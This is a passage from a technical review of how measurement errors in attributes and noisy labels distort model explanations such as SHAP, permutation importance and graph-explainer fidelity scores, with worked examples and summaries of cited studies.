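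Errors in a yes-or-no attribute cannot be classical, because they depend on the true value: a mistake can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0. The estimated effect still shrinks, and it shrinks more when the attribute is rare. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients smoke, and the records are wrong for 10% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, regardless of their health. The records then list 340 smokers, of whom 270 (79.4%) really smoke, and 660 non-smokers, of whom 30 (4.5%) smoke. The fitted effect of smoking is the true effect multiplied by the difference between these percentages, or about 0.75. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients smoke, the same error rates reduce the multiplier to about 0.32. Two attributes with equal effects and the same error rates can therefore rank far apart because one is less common.

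### How importance leaks to a correlated attribute

If the true effect is zero, λβ is also zero, so classical error in a model's only attribute cannot create a false effect. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the usual significance test remains valid in this case, although it detects fewer real effects. Neither result holds once the model has several correlated attributes.

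Consider an invented risk score that equals a patient's true blood pressure, so Y = X₁. Body weight, X₂, has no effect on the score but is correlated with blood pressure. Both attributes have a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. The clinic weighs patients accurately but measures blood pressure with a poor cuff, which records W = X₁ + U, where U has variance s. Least squares chooses the coefficients b₁ for W and b₂ for X₂ so that the leftover error is uncorrelated with both columns:

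(1 + s)b₁ + r·b₂ = 1

r·b₁ + b₂ = r

Rearranging the second equation gives b₂ = r(1 − b₁). The bracket is the weight that blood pressure has lost, and r is the proportion of it that body weight picks up. Substituting this into the first equation gives

b₁ = (1 − r²)/(1 + s − r²)

b₂ = rs/(1 + s − r²)

The table shows the effects when the cuff's error varies as much as true blood pressure does (s = 1). Each cell gives the value for blood pressure, followed by the value for body weight. The SHAP figures assume normally distributed data.

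| Measure | Exact readings | r = 0.5, s = 1 | r = 0.8, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 and 0 | 0.43 and 0.29 | 0.26 and 0.59 |
| Mean absolute SHAP score | 0.80 and 0 | 0.48 and 0.23 | 0.30 and 0.47 |
| Permutation importance | 2 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.16 | 0.28 and 0.69 |

At the higher correlation, all three measures rank the irrelevant attribute first. Its coefficient overtakes that of blood pressure once the error variance s exceeds (1 − r²)/r. This threshold is 1.5 when r is 0.5, but falls to 0.45 when r is 0.8 and 0.21 when r is 0.9. Modest differences in measurement error can therefore reverse the ranking of highly correlated attributes.

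If the cuff is completely useless, b₁ falls to 0 and b₂ rises to r, the coefficient body weight would have if the model had no blood-pressure column. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) also treats an omitted variable as the extreme case of a badly measured one. Measuring an important cause badly is therefore a concern for the same reason as leaving it out.

The SHAP scores for a single patient follow directly from the coefficients. If r = 0.8 and a patient's blood-pressure reading and weight are both one unit above average, interventional SHAP gives 0.26 to blood pressure and 0.59 to body weight. Observational SHAP gives nearly the same scores, 0.28 and 0.58. If the model had been trained on exact readings, the scores would have been 1 and 0. Both versions of SHAP still describe the fitted model exactly. For example, if the patient's recorded weight rose by one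 unit, the model's prediction would rise by 0.59.

Including body weight also makes the model more accurate. With the cuff reading alone, its mean squared error would be 0.50, and adding weight reduces this to 0.26. Weight is in effect a second, more accurate measure of blood pressure, so the clinic would be right to keep collecting it. But a patient who reads the same explanation and loses weight to lower her score would be making a mistake, because in this example only her blood pressure affects the score.

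Calculating importance scores on more accurate data does not reveal the problem. If the clinic bought an exact device and used its readings to calculate permutation importance for the existing model, the scores would still be 0.28 and 0.69. Only retraining the model on exact readings would change the ranking.

Leakage can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that X₂ does raise the risk slightly, so that Y = X₁ + 0.3X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of −0.8. With s = 1, the leak adds −0.59 to the coefficient of X₂, which falls from 0.3 to −0.29 and makes a harmful attribute look protective. In a large enough dataset, this false coefficient will be highly significant. The *Systematic review* reports that when several attributes contain errors, the bias in any one of them can go in either direction and the usual significance test becomes invalid, and leakage is one way this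 can happen.

### Suppressor variables

Body weight gained importance because it was correlated with the true value of the noisy attribute, but an attribute can also gain importance by being correlated with the error. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain how in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One electrode records a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = signal + disturbance. A second electrode records only the disturbance, so x₂ = disturbance. The signal is x₁ − x₂, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second electrode's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although it records none of the signal.

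Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another attribute. x₂ can have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ on average in the first channel but not in the second, and noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first and 0.92 for the weighted combination. The researchers warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

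*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. An accurate model corrects for this difference. If the normal level is 10 units higher in men, for instance, the model subtracts 10 for every man, and its explanation shows being male as evidence against the disease. A clinician could easily take this to mean that men are at lower risk.

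They then tested explanation methods on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared only in the left half of the images. A disturbance appeared in the upper left, where it overlapped with the signal, and in the upper right. Any importance given to the right half was therefore a mistake. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random signal pixel above a random pixel without signal, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification. SHAP did moderately well. Methods based on the covariance between each pixel and the model's output came close to a perfect score.

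Popular explanation methods can credit a suppressor because the best classifier gives it a nonzero weight when its noise is correlated with that of an informative attribute. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two such attributes, whose noise terms have standard deviations s₁ (informative) and s₂ (suppressor) and correlation c. In the best classifier, the suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the informative attribute's weight. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01. Interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by the attribute's value, so the suppressor gets credit whenever c is not zero. LIME approximately recovers the weights, and permutation importance is above zero for the suppressor. Observational SHAP also gives it credit.

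Haufe and colleagues recommend replacing the weights with the covariance between each attribute and the model's output. In the electrode example, the output is the signal itself, which has a positive covariance with the first channel and zero covariance with the second. In the blood-pressure example with r = 0.8, the covariances are 1 for blood pressure and 0.8 for body weight. They would be the same with a perfect cuff, because classical error does not change the covariance between an attribute and the target.

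The remedy has two limits. First, it measures an attribute's association with the target, not its own effect, so body weight still gets 0.8. Second, covariances depend on the units. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing each attribute by its standard deviation, but the error inflates the standard deviation of the cuff readings. Dividing by it lowers the value for blood pressure to 0.71, which puts body weight first again.

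Whether a suppressor counts as important also depends on the definition. Wilming and colleagues argue that an attribute should count only if it is statistically associated with the target. This suits a researcher looking for signs or causes of a disease, but a suppressor is important to an engineer who wants to know what the model needs to make accurate predictions. The definition would also exclude attributes that matter only in combination. If Y is x₁ times x₂, and each attribute is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with Y by itself, but together they determine it.

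### Visual salience in image attributions

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, from the same research group, reported in *Feature salience* that image attributions may depend on something else. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it was unrelated to the class. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark.

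The networks clearly learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 (0.5 is guessing) on pictures where the watermark was informative, but only 0.79 where it was uninformative. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets. Yet five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three conditions. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the training watermark had been informative explained only 2% to 3%.

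Brightness seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that darker pixels had larger numbers, the networks stayed about as accurate, but some methods, including the version of SHAP they tested, gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings.

Here the explanation is unfaithful to the model, unlike in cases of attenuation, leakage and suppression. However, the researchers took the absolute value of every attribution, which would have hidden any difference in sign between the conditions. Training also had some influence, because the watermark received more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the others. Still, in studies of noise in images, a network may have changed even if its heat map looks the same after someone adds errors to the training data.

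### Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks

Switching to a more flexible model does not remove these distortions, because they come from errors in the recorded values rather than from the model's linear form. A flexible model trained to minimise squared error on plenty of data approaches the average of Y for each combination of recorded values. In the example of blood pressure and body weight with r = 0.8, if the true values and errors are normally distributed, that average is 0.26W + 0.59X₂. A neural network or random forest that learned this average perfectly would therefore compute the same function as the linear model and have the same SHAP scores.

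Errors also change the shapes of the nonlinear relationships that flexible models can learn. Suppose that an event happens whenever X is above 0 and only then, and that the error in W varies as much as X does. If both are normally distributed, the chance of the event is 24% when W is −1, 50% when it is 0 and 76% when it is 1. A good model will learn this gradual rise, and a plot of its predictions will make risk appear to increase steadily with X, hiding the threshold that may be what a doctor most needs to know.

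The 2026 simulation study *Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error* is the broadest test of these effects. It covers classical error, misclassification, Berkson error from values that an algorithm or model assigns, and the error from giving everyone in a group the same value. The researchers tested each type of error on generalised linear models, support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees (XGBoost) and neural networks. The errors generally made predictions worse, and they could substantially change the permutation importance and ranking of highly predictive attributes. The effects depended on both the type of error and the model, so no single correction factor will fix every ranking. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the changes, because the researchers tuned each model separately for each dataset.

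Random forests are similarly sensitive to errors in survey data. Jiang, Gradus and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Measurement Error in Random Forests Using Quantitative Bias Analysis*, studied misclassified attributes in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, an American mental health survey from 2001 to 2003. Misclassification distorted both the forest's performance and its permutation importance scores. The correct scores for the survey data are unknown, so the researchers also simulated datasets for which they knew the correct scores. In these simulations, a correction based on assumed error rates recovered the right results.

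Correlated attributes can distort permutation importance even when every value is exact, so the effect of measurement error is harder to isolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) examines this in simulations with a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, each trained on 2,000 records. When the attributes were uncorrelated, the importance scores matched the true ones for all three models. When two attributes were strongly correlated, the models tended to give both more importance. One reason is that shuffling one of two correlated attributes creates combinations that never occur in real records, such as a very tall person with a toddler's weight, and the model's predictions for these may be arbitrary. A high score for an attribute that is strongly correlated with a noisy one may therefore come from leakage, from shuffling or from both. The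 protocol described earlier, which compares models trained on clean data with models trained on noisy data, separates the two effects because the true attributes are equally correlated in both datasets.

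## How wrong labels change what a model learns and what its explanation shows

Errors in a yes-or-no label depend on the true value and change what a model learns even with unlimited data. Independent errors in a numerical target, by contrast, leave a linear slope correct on average. How much label errors distort the explanation depends mainly on whether the error rate varies with the attributes.

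### The probability of a recorded label

Let η(x) be the true probability of the positive class for a record with attributes x, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Let ρ₁(x) be the probability that a true positive gets a negative label, and ρ₀(x) the probability that a true negative gets a positive one. A positive label can arise in two ways. Either the patient has the disease and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η, or the patient is healthy and the label is wrong, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η). The probability of a positive label is the sum:

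η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x))η(x) + ρ₀(x)(1 − η(x))

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) bases its theory of noisy labels on this formula, and *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) derives it step by step. A flexible model trained to predict probabilities approaches η̃ rather than η as the number of records grows. Menon and colleagues assume that ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1 for every x. If the sum were exactly 1, η̃ would equal ρ₀ whatever η was, and the labels would contain no information about the disease.

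### Uniform flips shrink every score by the same factor

Under uniform label noise both rates equal ρ, and the formula becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ

If ρ is 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.64.

Because SHAP averages differences between expected predictions, the added constant ρ cancels and the factor 1 − 2ρ multiplies every difference. Each score on the probability scale therefore becomes (1 − 2ρ)φ_j, where φ_j is the score that correct labels would give. With 10% of labels flipped (ρ = 0.1), every score is 20% too small, but the signs and order are correct. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, because taking a derivative also removes the constant and keeps the factor. Permutation importance based on squared error shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)² when the test labels have the same noise,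 and the order also stays the same.

If the two error rates do not vary with the attributes, class-dependent noise also leaves the ranking unchanged and multiplies the scores by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. With the error rates of the Dublin maternity records (14.3% and 2.3%), the scores would shrink to about 83% of their correct size if those rates were the same for all women.

Uniform flips also leave the best yes-or-no decision unchanged when the cut-off is 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even if the flip probability varies with x, as long as it is below one half and the same for both labels. Other cut-offs have to be adjusted. If 10% of the labels were flipped, a clinic that wants to treat everyone with a true risk above 20% would have to use a predicted risk of 26% as its cut-off.

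*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports results in line with this theory. It tested TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts new rows without further training. With up to 35% of the labels flipped at random, the network ranked cases as well as before, and most of its attention weights stayed on the two informative attributes. Attention weights are internal to the network and are not SHAP scores, so this is only indirect evidence about attributions.

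### Log-odds and models that are too simple

Software often explains classifiers on the log-odds scale, where uniform label flips shrink large values proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped, no group of patients can have a recorded rate above 90%, which caps the log-odds at 2.2. A true probability of 99% falls to 89.2%, and its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.1, while a true probability of 60% falls to 58%, and its log-odds fall only from 0.41 to 0.32. The explanation therefore understates the effect of attributes most when they make the outcome nearly certain.

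This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 10% of patients have a symptom that raises the log-odds of a disease by 5, and that half of patients smoke, which raises the log-odds by 1.5. Smoking and the symptom are independent, and a patient with neither has log-odds of −0.75. Each cell in the table gives the value for the symptom, then the value for smoking.

| Measure | Correct labels | 10% of labels flipped |
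|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP score, probability scale | 0.09 and 0.16 | 0.07 and 0.13 |
| Mean absolute SHAP score, log-odds scale | 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.38 and 0.54 |
| Logistic regression coefficient | 5 and 1.5 | 2.25 and 1.14 |

The SHAP figures are for a model flexible enough to learn the noisy probabilities exactly. Smoking ranks first on the probability scale with or without the label flips, but on the log-odds scale the flips move it from second to first.

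Logistic regression has a further difficulty because it must add the same amount to the log-odds for smoking in every patient. In the noisy data, smoking adds 1.18 for patients without the symptom and only 0.09 for those with it. No set of coefficients can match both, so the model fits a compromise that depends on how many patients of each kind are in the data. The symptom's coefficient shrinks by more than half, and smoking's by only a quarter. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) also warns that ignoring wrong labels severely biases logistic regression. Menon and colleagues cite a more extreme result from 2008, in which Long and Servedio showed that uniform flips can make common linear classifiers perform close to random guessing. The guarantee about 50% cut-offs holds only for models that can represent any function.

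### When the error rate depends on the attributes

If the flip rates vary with x, the explanation has a second source of importance. Differentiating η̃ with respect to the attributes gives

∇η̃ = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)∇η − η∇ρ₁ + (1 − η)∇ρ₀

where ∇ stands for the list of derivatives, one for each attribute. The term with ∇η is the true effect, shrunk as before. The term −η∇ρ₁ lowers the apparent effect of any attribute that makes missed cases more common, and (1 − η)∇ρ₀ raises the apparent effect of any attribute that makes false positives more common. An attribute with no influence on the disease still gets a nonzero derivative if it predicts labelling mistakes.

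In a hypothetical example, carriers of a gene variant (x₁ = 1) have a disease with probability 0.9, and everyone else (x₁ = 0) has it with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same in groups A and B. Doctors never diagnose a healthy person, but they miss 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B.

| | True probability | Recorded rate, group A | Recorded rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
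| Non-carriers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Belonging to group B appears to lower the risk by 27 percentage points for carriers and by 3 points for non-carriers. These values come from −η∇ρ₁, with the derivative replaced by the difference in miss rates: 0.9 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.3. Suppose the groups are equally large and half of each group carries the variant. With correct labels, the variant would have a SHAP score of +0.40 for carriers and −0.40 for non-carriers, and the group would have a score of zero. With the recorded labels, a carrier in group B gets +0.27 for the variant and −0.105 for the group. Averaged over all patients, group membership receives a fifth of the total importance and looks like a cause of the disease.

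The mistake does not show up in the model's accuracy, even on a test set with perfect labels. All four recorded rates are on the same side of 50% as the true probabilities, so the model makes the best possible decision for every patient and is right 90% of the time. Comparing the predicted probabilities with correct labels would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts a 54% chance of disease for carriers in group B, and 90% of them have it.

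More records of the same kind cannot help either, because the four recorded rates would be identical if doctors missed 10% of cases in both groups and the disease really were a third less common in group B (0.60 for carriers and 0.067 for non-carriers). The two situations call for opposite responses, since one is a failure of diagnosis and the other is a difference in health. Distinguishing them requires outside information about how the labels arose.

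Feature-dependent flips can distort an explanation even where Menon and colleagues guarantee the right decisions. Suppose 10% of labels flip in group A and 40% in group B, for healthy and sick patients alike. The recorded rates are then 0.82 in group A and 0.58 in group B for carriers, and 0.18 and 0.42 for non-carriers. Group B gets a SHAP score of −0.06 for carriers and +0.06 for non-carriers. These scores cancel in a signed average, so a linear model would give the group a coefficient of zero, but explanations for individual patients would still include it.

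Jackson and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in their benchmark of 22 models on 15 datasets. Flipping 30% to 40% of labels at random lowered the average accuracy of a boosted-tree model designed for noisy labels from 85.4% to 84.3%. Flipping 30% of labels in one subgroup of each dataset, such as people in poverty, changed only about 7% of all labels but lowered one neural network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) by 4.4% on average. In the unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97% while the gaps in the models' error rates between racial groups widened sharply. The study did not measure attributions, but larger errors in the targeted subgroup are what the formula predicts when a model has learned a false effect of membership.

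### Costs in place of illness, and other documented cases

The best-documented real case is the algorithm described earlier, which selected patients for a health programme by their predicted use of care. Systematic errors in a numerical label have much the same effect as those in a yes-or-no label. The model learns the true relationship plus the average error at each x. Because SHAP is linear, each feature's score is its score for the true relationship plus its score for the average error.

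*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's predictions of health costs, which it used as scores, with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an explanation of its scores could not have listed race. But past costs and other inputs can reflect the same difference in access to care as the costs it predicted.

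Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way and on the same attributes, changing only the outcome used as the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, then asked which attributes such a model should use. Using a synthetic version of the same data, they trained one model to predict future costs from all 150 predictors and another from only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. Adding an attribute can thus improve predictions of the recorded label while worsening predictions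 of the outcome that matters.

The researchers explain the mechanism by comparing two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little influence on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests correctly predicts more future arrests for that person, and its explanation shows the neighbourhood as raising the risk. For actual crime, the neighbourhood should lower the predicted risk. This argument assumes that the neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, which arrest records cannot confirm. When the researchers simulated a strong positive link between neighbourhood and crime, including the neighbourhood improved the predictions.

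Attributes that predict how closely doctors examine a patient can gain importance in the same way. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to preventing strokes, and the paper explains their significance by heavy use of health care. Patients who often see doctors have more chances to be diagnosed, so ρ₁ would be lower for them.

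Meyer, Mittag and Goerge, in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects*, linked three American household surveys to administrative records of food stamps in two states. Between 23% and 50% of the households that received food stamps did not report it. The errors depended on household attributes, with the surveys understating receipt among single parents, non-white people and low-income households. A model trained with the survey answers as labels would therefore underestimate the link between poverty and receiving food stamps.

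Wrong labels can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, studied health insurance in Ghana, where interviewers asked people who reported being insured to show their card. Education, religion and ethnicity were positively associated with being insured in conventional models, but negatively associated in both of the estimators that allow for misreporting. If everyone without a card is counted as uninsured, the only errors left are insured people recorded as uninsured. The recorded rate is then (1 − ρ₁)η, where η is the true coverage rate and ρ₁ is the share of insured people who are missed, and its direction depends on which factor changes more. For example, if true coverage fell from 50% to 45% with more schooling while the share of insured people recorded as insured rose from 60% to 80%, recorded coverage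 would rise from 30% to 36%.

Nobody knows the true insurance status of the people in the Ghanaian survey, so the reversal is only as reliable as the model of misreporting that produced it. Meyer and Mittag (2017) derived formulas for the bias when errors may depend on the attributes, and found that it usually shrinks the coefficients. They also found that wrongly assuming errors are unrelated to the attributes makes the bias worse in every estimator they examined. Correcting only for the average error rate can therefore give less accurate results than making no correction.

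### Too few records, and memorised mistakes

With limited data, even uniform flips can disturb a ranking of attributes, and those with weak effects will change places first. Flips shrink the real differences between records without making the labels any less variable, so chance has more influence on the fitted model. If a fraction ρ of labels is flipped, estimating an effect with the same relative precision takes at least 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many records. This multiplier is about 1.6 with 10% of labels flipped, 2.8 with 20% and 25 with 40%.

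Wrong labels reduce some models' accuracy more than others'. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell by 7 percentage points for logistic regression and by less than 1 for a random forest. The difference was similar for pictures of clothing. The forest averages 100 trees, which reduces the influence of any single mistake. The experiment used one random seed and measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the forest's explanation was as stable as its accuracy.

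A model with enough parameters can also memorise its wrong labels. Suppose a picture of an aeroplane is labelled "automobile". Most training pictures with wings are labelled "aeroplane", so the wings are evidence against the wrong label. To fit that label, the network has to use something peculiar to the picture, such as a pattern in the background. The formula for η̃ does not cover this case, because it describes a model that has learned the average label for each x, not the peculiarities of individual records.

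*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a simple network memorises wrong labels in two stages. Each training example combines a signal shared by its class with a random pattern of its own. The network first learns the signal and classifies even the mislabelled examples by their true class. Once it fits the correct labels well, most of the remaining error comes from the mislabelled examples, and the network reduces it by learning their individual patterns. In a simulation with 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped, the network's agreement with the wrong labels fell to zero and then rose, as the theory predicts.

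The researchers then trained a larger network on real photographs of aeroplanes and automobiles, with 20% of the labels flipped, and drew SHAP maps for mislabelled pictures during training. After 1 and 41 passes through the data, the maps highlighted wings and the outlines of cars. After 81 and 121 passes, they were messy and included noise in the background. Over the same period, the network learned to reproduce all of its wrong labels, and its accuracy on test pictures stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. This is direct evidence that memorisation affects the explanation, though the researchers judged the maps only by eye. Their theory covers only random flips. The maps are also for training pictures, where memorisation is strongest, so the attributions for new pictures may be less distorted.

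Human labelling mistakes leave similar traces. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measured how much each training example adds to the Fisher rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the examples pull the network's parameters. An example that the network can fit only by memorising it should add a direction of its own. In a set of pictures where human annotators had mislabelled about 40%, 94 of the 100 pictures that added most to the rank were mislabelled. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases a cleaning method on the related idea that noisy examples push a network towards irrelevant features and so receive unusual attributions.

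## Post-hoc explanations of models trained on noisy data

The distortions described so far would occur even if every explainer were perfectly accurate. Real explainers only approximate the model, and noisy training data might make them less accurate. A drop in an explanation's score can therefore mean that the model has learned something different, that the explanation is inaccurate, or that noise affects the score itself.

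### Graph networks trained on flipped labels

A graph neural network takes a graph of nodes and edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and can predict a label for the whole graph. A graph explainer selects the edges that mattered most to a prediction. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (Zhong, Jiang and Mottin, 2023) tested two of these explainers. GNNExplainer searches for the important edges of each graph separately, while PGExplainer trains one small network to select edges in all graphs.

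They applied both explainers to two types of graph network, GCN and GIN, on four datasets. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations, and Graph-Twitter contains 6,940 short texts, each labelled with one of three sentiments. The other two, BA-2motifs and BA-Multi-Shapes, each contain 1,000 artificial graphs whose label depends on an attached shape, such as a house or a ring. The researchers gave between 5% and 100% of the training graphs a wrong label, left the test labels unchanged and averaged the results of three runs.

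They scored the explanations with Fid+ and Fid−, the deletion scores mentioned earlier. If f is the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full graph G, and E is the part of the graph that the explainer selected, then

Fid+ = average of f(G) − f(G without E)

Fid− = average of f(G) − f(E alone)

A good explanation should have a high Fid+, because removing the important edges should change the prediction, and a Fid− near zero, because keeping only those edges should preserve it.

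On MUTAG, flipping 25% of the labels lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 0.818 to 0.768, but GNNExplainer's Fid+ fell from 0.375 to 0.142. On BA-2motifs, the GIN's accuracy rose from 0.980 to 0.990, while Fid+ fell from 0.486 to 0.205. Zhong and colleagues conclude that label noise that barely affects a network's accuracy can seriously damage its explanations. They also found that Fid+ recovered once more than half of the labels were wrong, and in most cases returned to about its original value when all were wrong.

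### Less confident predictions or wrongly chosen edges?

Zhong and colleagues noticed that the networks' probabilities changed when their accuracy did not, and they suggest that this misleads the explainers, which use the probabilities as input. Label noise also lowers Fid+ directly, because Fid+ is a difference between two probabilities and uniform label noise multiplies such differences by 1 − 2ρ, as derived earlier. The score would therefore fall even if the explainer kept choosing the same edges. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, estimates how much of the fall this direct effect explains.

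With two classes and more than half of the labels flipped, the network predicts the opposite class, and the factor 1 − 2ρ becomes 2ρ − 1. If the chosen edges stay the same, Fid+ should therefore fall to half its clean value when 25% of labels are flipped and to 0 at 50%, then rise to half its clean value at 75% and return to its full clean value at 100%. This assumes that the network learns the noisy probabilities exactly and that the same factor applies to graphs with edges removed.

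The table compares this prediction with four of the experiments. Each cell gives Fid+ as a multiple of its value without flips.

| Dataset, network and explainer | 25% flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted with unchanged edges | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN, GNNExplainer | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| BA-Multi-Shapes, GIN, GNNExplainer | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
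| MUTAG, GCN, GNNExplainer | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN, PGExplainer | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first of these experiments, the actual values of Fid+ were 0.486 without flips, then 0.205, −0.002, 0.209 and 0.477. The formula predicts this recovery because labels that are all wrong contain as much information as labels that are all correct.

In ten of the twelve combinations of three two-class datasets, two networks and two explainers, Fid+ was between 37% and 66% of its clean value with 25% of labels flipped, and between 90% and 123% with all labels flipped. The average over these ten was 71% with 10% of labels flipped, where the formula predicts 80%, and 45% with 25% flipped, where it predicts 50%. Less confident predictions would account for about 70% of the average fall at 10% flipped and 90% at 25%. The rest may come from explainers choosing the wrong edges,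 or from networks being less confident than the formula assumes.

PGExplainer did fail in the other two combinations, which pair it with a GIN on the two artificial datasets. On BA-2motifs, its Fid+ fell from 0.316 to 0.004 with only 15% of labels flipped. It was still 0.006 when all labels were flipped, although the network had by then learned the reversed rule almost perfectly. Removing the edges PGExplainer selected hardly changed the network's predictions, while keeping only those edges lowered the predicted probability by 0.463, so the network was not relying on them.

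Graph-Twitter has three classes, for which the factor is 1 − 1.5ρ, or 0.63 at 25% flips. Three of its four combinations were close, at 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67. The fourth, GNNExplainer with a GCN, fell to 0.27. The published scores are not enough to determine whether the network or the explainer was responsible.

### Why Fid− improves as the labels get worse

A lower Fid− is supposed to mean a better explanation. For GNNExplainer and the GIN on BA-2motifs, it fell from 0.486 to 0.204 when 25% of the training labels were flipped, and to −0.002 at 50%. By this measure, the explanations of a network trained on random labels would be nearly perfect. Fid− is so low because such a network gives almost every graph the same probability, so keeping only part of a graph barely changes the output. Zhong and colleagues therefore reject Fid− for studies of noise, but they keep Fid+, which a nearly constant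 output also pushes toward zero.

Both scores are doubtful even without noise. With clean labels, Fid+ and Fid− were both 0.486 in this experiment, and both were 0.496 for the GCN on the same data, so keeping only the supposedly important edges damaged the predictions as much as removing them. A likely reason is that such tests feed the network fragments unlike the graphs it was trained on, as *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes.

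If a confident network puts every incomplete graph in the same class, and the two classes are equally common, the predicted probability falls by nearly 1 for half of the graphs and by nearly 0 for the other half. Fid+ and Fid− are then both about 0.5, whichever edges the explainer selects. The scores on the artificial datasets fit this pattern, although averages alone cannot confirm it.

*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) points out that, for time series, the fall in a model's score after deletion depends both on whether the explainer found the right inputs and on how close the record is to the boundary between classes. Corrupting the 15% of time points that a version of SHAP ranked highest produced an average normalised fall of 0.66, but for some records the score hardly moved. Label noise changes how confident a model is, so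 raw deletion scores from models trained on clean and noisy labels are not directly comparable. Dividing Fid+ by the fall caused by removing the same number of random edges would help, because label noise should shrink both by the same factor.

The only direct evidence about edges in the study by Zhong and colleagues is a drawing of one MUTAG molecule. The researchers treat its nitro groups as the key feature. PGExplainer missed these groups when 50% of the labels were flipped but found them when all of them were flipped. At 50%, the labels contained no information about mutations, so they gave the network no basis for relying on nitro groups. An explanation that highlighted the groups anyway could have been wrong about the network.

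For the artificial graphs, the researchers knew which edges formed the shape that determined the label, but they reported only the Fid scores. Counting how many of those edges each explainer found would have distinguished wrongly chosen edges from less confident predictions. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with such a count.

### A simulated steel furnace

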